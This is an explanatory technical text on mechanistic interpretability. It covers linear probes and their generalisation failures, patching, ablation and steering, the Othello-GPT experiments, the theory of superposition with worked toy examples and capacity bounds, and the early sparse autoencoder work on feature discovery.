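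Even a simple and selective probe can detect the wrong property. For example, a probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities might detect how probable the text is rather than whether it is true, because a true statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" is also more probable than a false alternative. Negation reverses this relation. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns the highest probability of any country to "France", which makes the statement false. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes failed on sentences with "not". Marks and Tegmark therefore included negated statements, along with non-factual text with likely or unlikely endings.

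They also found signs that truth becomes a more general concept in larger models. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y", but in the 70-billion-parameter model, both separated in the same direction.

What a probe learns to detect depends partly on its negative examples. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) points out that a probe trained to distinguish politicians' names from random words may only detect people. If the negative examples are names of non-politicians, the probe may detect anything political, including "the Democratic Party". Such confusions can make probes perform worse on new data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that predicted how well people had mastered a language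 they were learning. Performance fell by 37.9 per cent on texts from a different source, apparently because the probes had relied on the texts' language and topic.

### Tests on new models and new texts

The remedy is to test probes on data that differ from the training data in a known way. Recent results suggest that changing the model can be less of a problem than changing the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes probes trained to detect harmful requests in base models from four families. The probes worked about as well on two successors of each model, a reasoning model and a chat model, although further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees. But on an independent set of prompts, they flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sounded harmful, and a threshold chosen on one dataset didn't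 work on another.

Probes can carry over between unrelated models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's, using unlabelled neutral text. Probes converted with this map kept 81 to 91 per cent of their performance above chance. Steering vectors lost more of their effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models, though nine pairs were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had fixed in advance.

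Probes can also fail on text unlike their training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini models performed poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct and found that they largely failed to separate correct from incorrect answers when their training data came from a different task. A new probe trained on the same task as the test data could still do well. A probe's failure on new text therefore doesn't mean that the information is missing, since the model may encode it differently there.

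*Legible Failures* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for prompts in which a model has to track which person or thing has which obligation. In all six models tested, a probe trained once detected errors better than the model's own confidence did, even with new vocabulary, new irrelevant text or more competing information. The probe may have kept working because none of these changes altered the task itself.

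### Patching, ablation and steering

Even a robust probing result does not show that a model uses the information the probe detects. *Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that this information may be epiphenomenal, meaning that it is present in the activations but has no effect on the output. To test whether it has an effect, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes.

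Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with one statement labelled TRUE and one labelled FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt differed only in having "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true. They ran the Toronto prompt first and saved the residual stream vector for every token at every layer. Then they ran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing a single vector with the corresponding one from the Toronto run and letting the model finish its computation. For each replacement, they recorded how much more probable "TRUE" became relative to "FALSE".

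Replacing vectors had a large effect in three places: the name of the city, where the vectors presumably encode Chicago or Toronto; the end of the prompt, where they already encode the answer; and the end of the statement, including the full stop, where Marks and Tegmark looked for a representation of truth.

Patching is good at locating information, and it uses activations that the model itself produces. But it copies every difference between the two vectors. The vector at the full stop might encode that the statement is true, or only that Toronto and Canada are closely associated, and patching can't distinguish between these. Copying only the component along a proposed direction is a more specific test.

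Ablation removes something and measures what the model loses. For a direction u of length 1, the formula is

h ← h − (h · u) u

so removing u = (1, 0) from h = (3, 2) leaves (0, 2). For a neuron, researchers replace its activation with zero or with its average value. If performance drops, the model was relying on the component in some way, although the drop can also come from activations that later layers never encountered in training. If nothing happens, the model may still use the component but have the same information elsewhere.

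Steering adds a scaled vector to an activation: h ← h + αv. The vector can come from a probe, a difference of means or a sparse autoencoder (explained in a later section). If the output changes as predicted, the later layers respond to the direction, but this doesn't prove that the model normally relies on it, especially if α is so large that the activations leave their usual range. Researchers should also compare the effect with that of a random vector of the same length. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), one steering method increased the reward during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size.

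Unlike most concepts, the state of a board game comes with rules that determine how the model's output should change after an intervention. This is why a small game-playing model became the classic demonstration of probing followed by intervention.

### Othello-GPT

In the game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the player then turns the trapped discs over. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs already on the board.

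Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as E3 or D6, and the training data did not contain the rules, the board or the colours of the discs. The trained model's top prediction was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another model without any games that began with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent.

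The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent for a model with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7 per cent at the seventh layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time on the random model, so the probe's extra capacity can't explain the result.

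Next they edited the model's activations to change the board they represented. To turn a white disc on E6 black, for example, they moved the activations in small steps in a direction calculated to make the probe classify E6 as black. They repeated the edit at each subsequent layer because one edit was not enough. In one example, the next layer restored the original disc, probably because it could still draw on information from before the edit.

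If the model uses its internal board to choose moves, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. Li and colleagues tested this on 1,000 positions, counting the illegal moves the model predicted and the legal ones it missed. The model averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards that can't occur in any legal game, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could not have memorised the moves for these boards, so this is strong evidence that it works them out from an internal board.

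Li and colleagues concluded that the representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found a linear encoding that distinguishes the current player's discs from the opponent's. If the model encodes the current player's discs as 1 and the opponent's as −1, a black disc is 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A linear probe therefore can't use this number to identify black, but a nonlinear probe can by combining it with information about whose turn it is.

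This discovery also made the edits much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer instead of calculating many small steps. Adding the vector reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also remove a disc from the board by adding a vector for "empty", which reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

However, the model's representation of the board explains only part of how it predicts moves. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it had worked out the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. Editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves in these late positions. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model combines several ways of finding legal moves. An intervention can show that a representation contributes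 to the output without ruling out other contributions.

Later studies, which *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises, found linear representations of the board even in transformers with one layer and one attention head.

### How few neurons are enough?

A probe's direction can involve every neuron in a layer, so it doesn't show whether the concept depends on a few neurons or thousands. Gurnee and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with sparse probing, in which at most k of the probe's weights can be nonzero. With k = 1, the probe can use only one neuron. They trained sparse probes for more than 100 properties on the MLP neurons of seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

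Finding the best neurons is difficult because 2,000 neurons can form over a billion groups of three. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the property. They then repeatedly trained a probe and discarded the neurons with the smallest weights, or used an exact search if they wanted only a few neurons.

Researchers can judge a probe by its precision, the share of its detections that are correct, and its recall, the share of all positive examples that it detects. Suppose a probe detects French words by checking whether a single neuron activates, and that neuron activates on 40 out of 100 French words and on nothing else. The probe's precision is 1 and its recall is 0.4, which suggests that the neuron responds to something narrower than French, perhaps French nouns. The F1 score combines the two measures as 2 × precision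 × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.57 in this example.

Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons that activated almost only on French text or on code in the programming language Go. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, raised the prediction error on French text by 8 per cent and barely affected other languages. Doing the same to one such neuron in the largest model, which has about 524,000, raised the error by only 0.2 per cent. A neuron can therefore detect French accurately even when the model hardly depends on that neuron.

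Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that all activated on the phrase "social security". Each also activated on many unrelated phrases, but the sum of the three activations was higher for "social security" than for almost any other combination of words the researchers observed. They interpreted this as superposition, which the next section explains. However, a concept can require several neurons without superposition. For example, a model could detect living female football players with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football.

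High scores can be misleading here too. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 as a detector of scientific paper titles, but titles accounted for fewer than half of all its activations. The rest were for section headings, which are so rare among randomly chosen words that they barely affected the score.

### When steering works

Steering is less reliable than the early successes suggested. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors from seven types of prompts. All seven had the desired effect on average, but the effect varied greatly between inputs and was often the opposite of the one intended.

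Steering worked better when the differences within the example pairs used to build the vector pointed in similar directions. Suppose two pairs have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. Differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) are just as long, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with their average, (1, 0), so the average represents neither pair well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes most failures to differences in direction rather than length.

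Bhattarai and Alhanai later extended this finding from Llama to two other model families. Agreement between pairs correlated with steerability at 0.63 to 0.82, depending on the model, about as strongly as their ratio of separation to variance did. More elaborate geometric measures did worse. In their artificial activations, the ratio was almost unrelated to how much the concepts' directions overlapped and only weakly related to how many concepts were active at once. Interference between concepts may therefore matter less for steering than a poor estimate of a concept's direction.

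The best layer for probing is not always the best layer for steering. The two were the same in Agarwal and colleagues' study, but *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), a study of speech-recognition models, found that this does not hold in general. When the researchers steered Whisper along the direction for a speaker's sex or gender, a layer's probe accuracy was unrelated to the benefit of steering there. Probing worked best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23. For age in another model, HuBERT, the best layers were 13 for probing and 12 for steering.

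Steering a model towards correct answers has been especially difficult. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including a probe, a difference of means and three trained methods. All seven changed the model's answers, but none consistently increased the number of correct ones. The tests were small. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a study of medical triage in which a probe detected hazards with an AUROC of 0.98, but four kinds of intervention failed to use that information.

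Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on questions about little-known facts, so that they would decline to answer instead of answering wrongly. Steering made the models decline 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently, but only 2 to 5 points more often on questions where they had repeatedly given the same wrong answer. It rarely produced the correct answer, even when the model had given it in another attempt at the same question.

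Other attempts have gone better. In *Don't Ask* (2026), researchers steered models along probe directions and had another model judge the responses. The judge picked the response steered towards the intended state in 63 to 97 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model and concept, against 50 per cent expected by chance. *Legible Failures* reports more correct answers in all eight models it tested. Its method used a probe to identify which of six answers the context supported, and changed the activations only if the model was about to give a different one.

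These results may be mixed because a mood or tone can affect many different responses in the same way, so one vector may be enough. Correct answers have no such common content, and a general vector for correctness does not favour any particular answer. The method in *Legible Failures* avoids this problem because its correction depends on the question. But the studies also differ in their models, tasks and measures, and none of them tests this explanation directly.

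## How can a model hold more concepts than it has dimensions?

The residual stream in DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 7,168 numbers wide, so it has room for at most 7,168 directions that are all at right angles to each other. A chatbot can write about far more people, places, chemicals and programming functions than that. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a readout along one feature's direction also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This interference can stay small because spaces with many dimensions contain a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles, and because only a few features are active at once.

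Three lines in a plane can't all be more than 60 degrees apart, so at least one pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or more, ignoring the sign. Higher dimensions have much more room. Suppose we fill vectors of width d with random entries of 1/√d and −1/√d. A standard calculation that Garg and colleagues use shows that the probability of two such vectors having a cosine similarity beyond ±μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). For d = 7,168 and μ = 0.1, this bound is less than one in a quadrillion, so there is a set of about 60 million directions in which no pair exceeds 0.1, and doubling the width would square that number.

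Small overlaps can still add up. If ten active features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the direction of an inactive eleventh, the eleventh reads 1, as though it were fully active. If only two are active, it reads 0.2, which is easy to tell apart from 1. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive for most inputs. Sparsity is plausible for text, since a soup recipe is rarely also about contract law, but nobody can measure it exactly without a list of the model's features.

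### A toy model

To get around the lack of such a list, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. Each input x is a list of m features. A feature is 0 with probability S, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to d numbers, with d smaller than m, and then tries to rebuild it:

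h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Wᵀh is the list of dot products of h with all these directions, so the network reads each feature along the same direction it uses to write it. The bias b is a learned number for each feature. Training minimises the loss

L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

added up over all features and inputs, where the importance I_i determines how much an error on feature i costs.

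In one experiment, the network had 20 features of decreasing importance and five dimensions. A version without the ReLU always represented the five most important features at right angles and did not represent the other 15. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it represented more than five of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. At first it placed pairs of features in opposite directions along the same line, and at higher sparsity it used more complicated arrangements.

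Shi and colleagues explain the role of the ReLU with an example in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The network stores h = x₁ − x₂, then recovers x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h). This fails only when both features are active, because h is then 0 and so are both outputs. The total expected squared error is 2p². If the network instead stored only x₁ and always output 0 for x₂, the error would be p. Sharing the dimension therefore reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005 when p = 0.05, but makes no difference when p = 0.5.

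Without the ReLU, an active x₁ would give x₂ a reading of −1 even when x₂ is absent, so the readout would be wrong whenever either feature is active. Even the best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, no matter how rare the features are. This is why sparsity alone did not produce superposition in the linear version.

Elhage and colleagues also varied the importance and sparsity of features in very small networks. A feature could be ignored, share a dimension or have one to itself, and the changes between these outcomes were abrupt. To study larger networks, they calculated the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets:

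D_i = |w_i|² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²

where w_i is the direction of feature i and ŵ_i is the same vector scaled to length 1. Two features in opposite directions each get 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at values such as 1/2, 2/3 for three features in a triangle, 3/4 for four in a tetrahedron and 2/5 for five in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that such neat shapes were at least partly peculiar to their toy model.

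### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon appeared when they trained a network with two dimensions and five equally important features, each active 5 per cent of the time. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap of cos 72° = 0.31. All other pairs are 144 degrees apart and have an overlap of cos 144° = −0.81. The table shows the readings for features that are either 0 or 1, directions of length 1 and a bias of −0.31.

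| Feature | Reading when only 1 is active | After bias and ReLU | Reading when 1 and 3 are active | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the bias cancels the positive interference with its neighbours and the ReLU removes the negative interference with the other two. The bias also lowers feature 1's reading to 0.69, so trained networks compensate with longer vectors. With vectors of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.44, for instance, feature 1 reads 1.44 − 0.44 = 1 and its neighbours read almost 0. A weakly active feature, such as one with a strength of 0.3, would still read 0.

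When features 1 and 3 are both active, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Feature 2 is inactive but lies between them, so it reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the bias and ReLU, the readout wrongly shows feature 2 as the only active feature.

Two neighbouring features can be active together without this problem. If 1 and 2 are active, the readout is 1.31 − 0.31 = 1 for each of them and 0 for the others. Only non-neighbouring pairs and a few rarer combinations fail, and these make up about 1 per cent of inputs if each feature is active 5 per cent of the time. A network that gave two features a dimension each and ignored the other three would miss at least one active feature in 14 per cent of inputs. The placement of the features also matters, and a later section describes how it changes when some features tend to occur together.

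In the failed case, the sum of directions 1 and 3 is 0.62 times direction 2. If features can have any strength, no procedure can tell whether features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1 or feature 2 is active at strength 0.62. But if every feature is either 0 or 1, a more elaborate procedure could rule out 0.62 and find the correct pair. The number of features a layer can hold therefore also depends on how later computations read them.

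### How many features fit

Suppose a layer has d dimensions and there are m features, of which at most k are active at once. The table shows how large d must be, omitting constant factors and the dependence on the permitted error.

| Readout | Guarantee | Width |
|---|---|---|
| One dot product per feature | Small error for every combination of k features | k² log m is enough; at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary |
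| One dot product per feature, random directions | Small error with high probability for a given combination | k log m is enough |
| A search for the combination that best explains the activations | Exact recovery of every combination | k log(m/k) is enough |

Garg and colleagues proved the bounds in the first row, for linear decoding of every combination. To see why k² log m is enough, suppose the permitted error is ε and no two directions overlap by more than ε/k. Then k active features can add at most ε to any reading. Random directions satisfy this condition once d exceeds about 4k² ln(m)/ε². For a million features, ten of them active, and a permitted error of 0.5, this is about 22,000 dimensions. Twenty active features would require four times as many dimensions, but going from a million features to a trillion would only double the number. For a fixed number of active features and a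 fixed permitted error, the total number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The lower bound shows that no choice of directions can do much better, even if reading and writing use different vectors. If the layer is too narrow, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair with interference above ε/k. By a counting argument, some feature must then have at least 2k others that interfere with it this strongly, and at least k of these change its reading in the same direction. If k of those are the only active features, their combined interference exceeds ε.

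A bias and a ReLU hardly help here, although they were essential in the toy model. An increasing function such as ReLU never puts a lower reading above a higher one, so it can't repair a case in which a feature reads higher when absent than when present. In the pentagon, feature 2 reads 0.62 when features 1 and 3 are active without it, while feature 1 reads only 0.19 when it is active together with feature 3. Garg and colleagues proved that essentially the same lower bound holds for features that are 0 or 1, even with a bias and any increasing activation function. The toy model does well because it only needs a low average error, and the combinations that fail are rare.

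Nonlinear decoding can do better in the worst case. Compressed sensing is a branch of mathematics that deals with recovering sparse signals from few measurements. One of its standard methods finds the list of feature strengths with the smallest total strength that would produce the observed activations. With suitable directions, this recovers every combination exactly, and doubling the number of active features only roughly doubles the width needed. But it requires solving an optimisation problem for each input, whereas a neuron can compute a dot product in one step.

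Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, showed that linear decoding also needs far fewer dimensions if it may occasionally fail. When directions are random, some of the interference is positive and some negative, so the contributions of k active features mostly cancel and their sum typically grows with √k instead of k. Without other noise, the sufficient width is

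d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For a million features, ten of them active, an error of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1 per cent, this is about 1,500 dimensions, compared with 22,000 for the guarantee that covers every combination.

This result is closer to what a language model needs, since a model doesn't have to handle every conceivable combination of topics. But it assumes that the directions are random and that the set of active features doesn't depend on them, and training isn't designed to satisfy either assumption. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative. He also cites a proof that transformers can carry out step-by-step decoding algorithms, so a model could in principle use features that no single dot product can read, though it is unknown whether any model does.

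### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

A neuron can respond to several unrelated features without any superposition. The definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues use does not mention neurons. It requires that each feature's direction overlap with that of at least one other feature, and that a single decoding procedure recover all the features with a given accuracy.

In the earlier example of French and questions, the three neurons were polysemantic even though the two directions were at right angles, so that example fails the first condition. The same happens if we start with one neuron per feature. The directions are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), and rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, but the dot product of the directions is still 0.

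Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident, even when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own. In work by Lecomte and others, described by Shi and colleagues, the random starting weights sometimes connect two features to the same neuron, and training can preserve this arrangement if it includes noise or a penalty that favours few active neurons.

Superposition can still cause polysemanticity. Elhage and colleagues trained another version of their toy model with a ReLU on the hidden layer, so that each hidden dimension was a neuron. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature when features were often active. As the features became sparser, the neurons became polysemantic, and at some levels of sparsity the network contained both kinds of neuron. According to Shi and colleagues, no one has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained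 model. A later section covers the dispute over whether the MLP neurons of language models are in superposition.

### Storing features and computing with them

The original toy model only had to reproduce its input. A language model also has to compute new features from old ones. For example, it might combine "in French" and "is a question" into a feature that is active only for French questions. Computing many such combinations takes more neurons than storing the results.

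In 2024, Adler and Shavit compared the width a network needs to store features with the width it needs to compute combinations of them, in a proof that Shi and colleagues summarise. If only a fixed number of features are active at once, the width needed to store m features grows with log m. But a network that can be set up to compute any chosen list of m combinations needs a width of at least about √(m log m), assuming a fixed number of layers and fixed-precision weights. Raising m from a million to a trillion doubles the first width and multiplies the second by about 1,400. The network can still have far fewer neurons than features, and a single specialised task may need fewer than this bound suggests.

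A construction by Hänni and others shows how neurons can share such computations. Each neuron adds up a random selection of features that are 0 or 1, with a bias of −1, so it activates only if at least two of its inputs are active. A neuron connected to "French", "question" and "legal" has an activation of ReLU(1 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 1 for a French question, and the same activation for a French legal text. Averaging over many neurons connected to both "French" and "question" distinguishes the two, because all of them activate for a French question, but only the few that are also connected to "legal" activate for a French legal text.

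Hänni and others also proved that suitable layers with random weights make all such combinations readable. A probe that detects French questions is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to compute this feature, let alone that the model uses it.

It is less clear whether training leads to computation in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each feature. This would normally take two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but when the features were sparse, the network shared neurons between them.

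Later experiments on a similar task produced conflicting results, which Shi and colleagues review. Dan Braun and others trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Its error was lower than that of a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which looked like evidence of computation in superposition. Bhagat and others then found that this advantage disappeared when they removed an unintended term in the task that mixed the features together.

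Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained networks on the corrected task. With the usual squared error, the network again handled half the features and ignored the others. When they raised errors to the fourth power instead, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network used five to seven neurons for each feature and ten to twelve features for each neuron. They could change which feature appeared in the output by moving the activation pattern from one feature's neurons to another's, so the network did rely on this shared code. The training objective evidently determines whether such a code develops. Language models are trained on the probability of the next token, a different objective from either of these, so the results don't carry over directly.

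### Evidence from trained models

The capacity bounds are mathematical theorems, and the experiments described so far used small networks and artificial data. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear which of their findings would apply to real networks. Evidence from models trained on real data is less direct because researchers don't know in advance which features these models represent.

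In 2018, before the work on toy models, Sanjeev Arora and others studied words with several meanings, such as "tie". Under a simplified mathematical model of how text arises, they proved that the vector for such a word is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its meanings, with larger weights for the more common meanings. They also recovered these meanings from actual word vectors by expressing each vector as a weighted sum of a few components. This supports the idea that one vector can hold several overlapping features, but the study covered fixed word vectors, not a language model's activations.

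In language models, the three "social security" neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found are among the best-known examples. However, the phrase could also be a combination of finer properties, each with its own neuron. Shi and colleagues also point out that the study didn't try to show the stronger claim that the layer represents more features than it has neurons.

Adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause a network to make mistakes, also provide indirect evidence. If feature directions overlap, small changes to many features can add up to a large error in one of them. In the toy model, vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition developed. Stevinson and others trained small classifiers on artificial data and found that none of 1,000 attacks succeeded once the network had as many dimensions as classes. In image-recognition transformers, they found that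 successful attacks correlated with the overlap of class directions. These correlations fit the explanation, but networks may also be vulnerable for other reasons.

Shi and colleagues describe a study in which Liu and colleagues at MIT propose that superposition helps explain neural scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size and its prediction error. If a model represents all its features in roughly random directions, the average squared overlap between two of them is 1/d, where d is the model's width, or number of dimensions. When the loss comes mainly from this interference, doubling the width should halve the loss. Simulations with a toy model confirmed this prediction when superposition was strong. When some features were much rarer than others, the relationship changed and depended on how quickly frequency declined from the most common features to the rarest.

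Liu and colleagues then compared open language models of different widths and found that the part of the loss that depends on width, d, fell in proportion to d^(−0.91 ± 0.04). Doubling the width would reduce that part to 53 per cent of its value, close to the predicted half. For this comparison, they treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined the overlaps between rows of the unembedding matrix. Some overlap is unavoidable because the vocabulary has many more tokens than the model has dimensions.

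The similar exponents make the explanation plausible but don't show that interference causes the loss. A stronger test would change the model's width or how often features occur, and check whether the measured interference predicts the change in loss. The study did not measure the intermediate layers, so it provides no direct evidence that features such as "in French" are in superposition there.

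## How are features found without deciding in advance what to look for?

A probe can find only a concept that a researcher has already thought of, because someone has to label the examples. In Othello-GPT, for example, linear probes worked only once researchers labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which needs no labels, is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to rebuild a language model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. They then read the texts that activate each entry and try to work out what it stands for.

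The method assumes superposition, in which each activation vector is the sum of a few directions out of a very large number. The same directions would then recur in different combinations across billions of vectors. An algorithm might find them by searching for a set of directions that can reconstruct each vector using as few of them as possible.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a list f with one number for each dictionary entry, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation of h:

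f = ReLU(W_enc h + b)

ĥ = W_dec f + c

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one dictionary entry, and f_i is the amount of direction i in the reconstruction. The weights and the biases b and c are learned. The dictionary usually has many more entries than h has numbers. Researchers call the entries features, although it is an open question how well they match the features the model uses.

Training minimises the average of this loss over a large collection of activation vectors:

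L = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ f_i |d_i|

where d_i is column i of W_dec. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and the constant λ sets its weight. The factor |d_i| closes a loophole, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making every f_i small and every column long.

Suppose h = (3, 5), the dictionary has three entries, and the biases are b = (−4, −4, 0) and c = 0. For simplicity, each encoder row equals its entry's direction, though real SAEs learn the two separately.

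| Entry | Direction | W_enc h + b | After ReLU | After TopK with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

With ReLU, the reconstruction is 1 × (0, 1) + 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 5.64), and the squared error is 0.48² + 0.64² = 0.64. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 6.8 = 0.68 and the loss is 1.32. Training would adjust the weights and biases slightly to lower the loss.

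The last column shows a common variant, the TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest numbers and sets the others to zero. Its reconstruction is (3.48, 4.64), with a squared error of 0.36. It needs no penalty because k already limits the number of active features, so it avoids the bias that the penalty introduces. With the penalty, if a single feature of length 1 has a true strength of a, the loss (a − f)² + λf is lowest at f = a − λ/2, so the SAE always underestimates the strength. A drawback of the TopK SAE is that it uses the same number of features for a comma as for a technical term.

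The exact methods for recovering sparse signals mentioned in the previous section can outperform a single encoder layer. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried several dictionary learning methods and worried that the stronger ones might recover features the model can't access. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer, so the model could plausibly access the features the encoder finds.

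### Labels and how to score them

A trained SAE has thousands or millions of unnamed features. To label a feature, researchers usually collect the passages in which it is most active and have a language model describe what those passages have in common. They then test whether a language model given only the label can predict where the feature is active in other passages.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three such tests. In simulation, the scoring model predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, which takes less compute, the scoring model only identifies which passages contain a token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the scoring model decides whether the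 marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. If half of 20 passages are positive examples and the model classifies 17 correctly, its accuracy is 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A label can fit the top examples and still be wrong. The strongest activations of a polysemantic neuron may all come from one topic and the weaker ones from others, so a careful test includes weak activations as well. Most tests also measure precision better than recall. Researchers can easily check whether the text that activates a "French" feature is French, but to find out how much French the feature misses, they need an unbiased collection of examples of the concept. Such a collection is difficult to assemble for anything more abstract than a language.

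### Towards Monosemanticity

Two groups developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for language models at about the same time: Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024), and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. Both wanted a replacement for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Bricken's group studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

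They trained SAEs of different sizes on 8 billion activation vectors and concentrated on one with 4,096 features, of which about 3,600 were active often enough to study. Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, then rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at several ranges of activation for each, 412 in total. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not guess what it represented. The median score for features was 12, and the group regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. Jermyn was the only rater, which limits the evidence, but automated tests also favoured the features. Given only a label, a language model could tell which tokens a feature made more likely in 74 per cent of cases, compared with 58 per cent for neurons and 50 per cent by chance.

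The best-tested features were ones that a simple program could check, such as a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share was 25 per cent among the weakest activations and 98 per cent among the strongest. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron came close to matching the feature, and the one with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

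The feature missed some Arabic, including the prefix "al-", where a different feature was active. So even a successful feature may not cover the whole concept in its label.

### Scaling Monosemanticity and the Golden Gate Bridge

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extended the method from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, a chatbot model Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time. In the largest SAE, 65 per cent of features were not active on any of 10 million test tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use.

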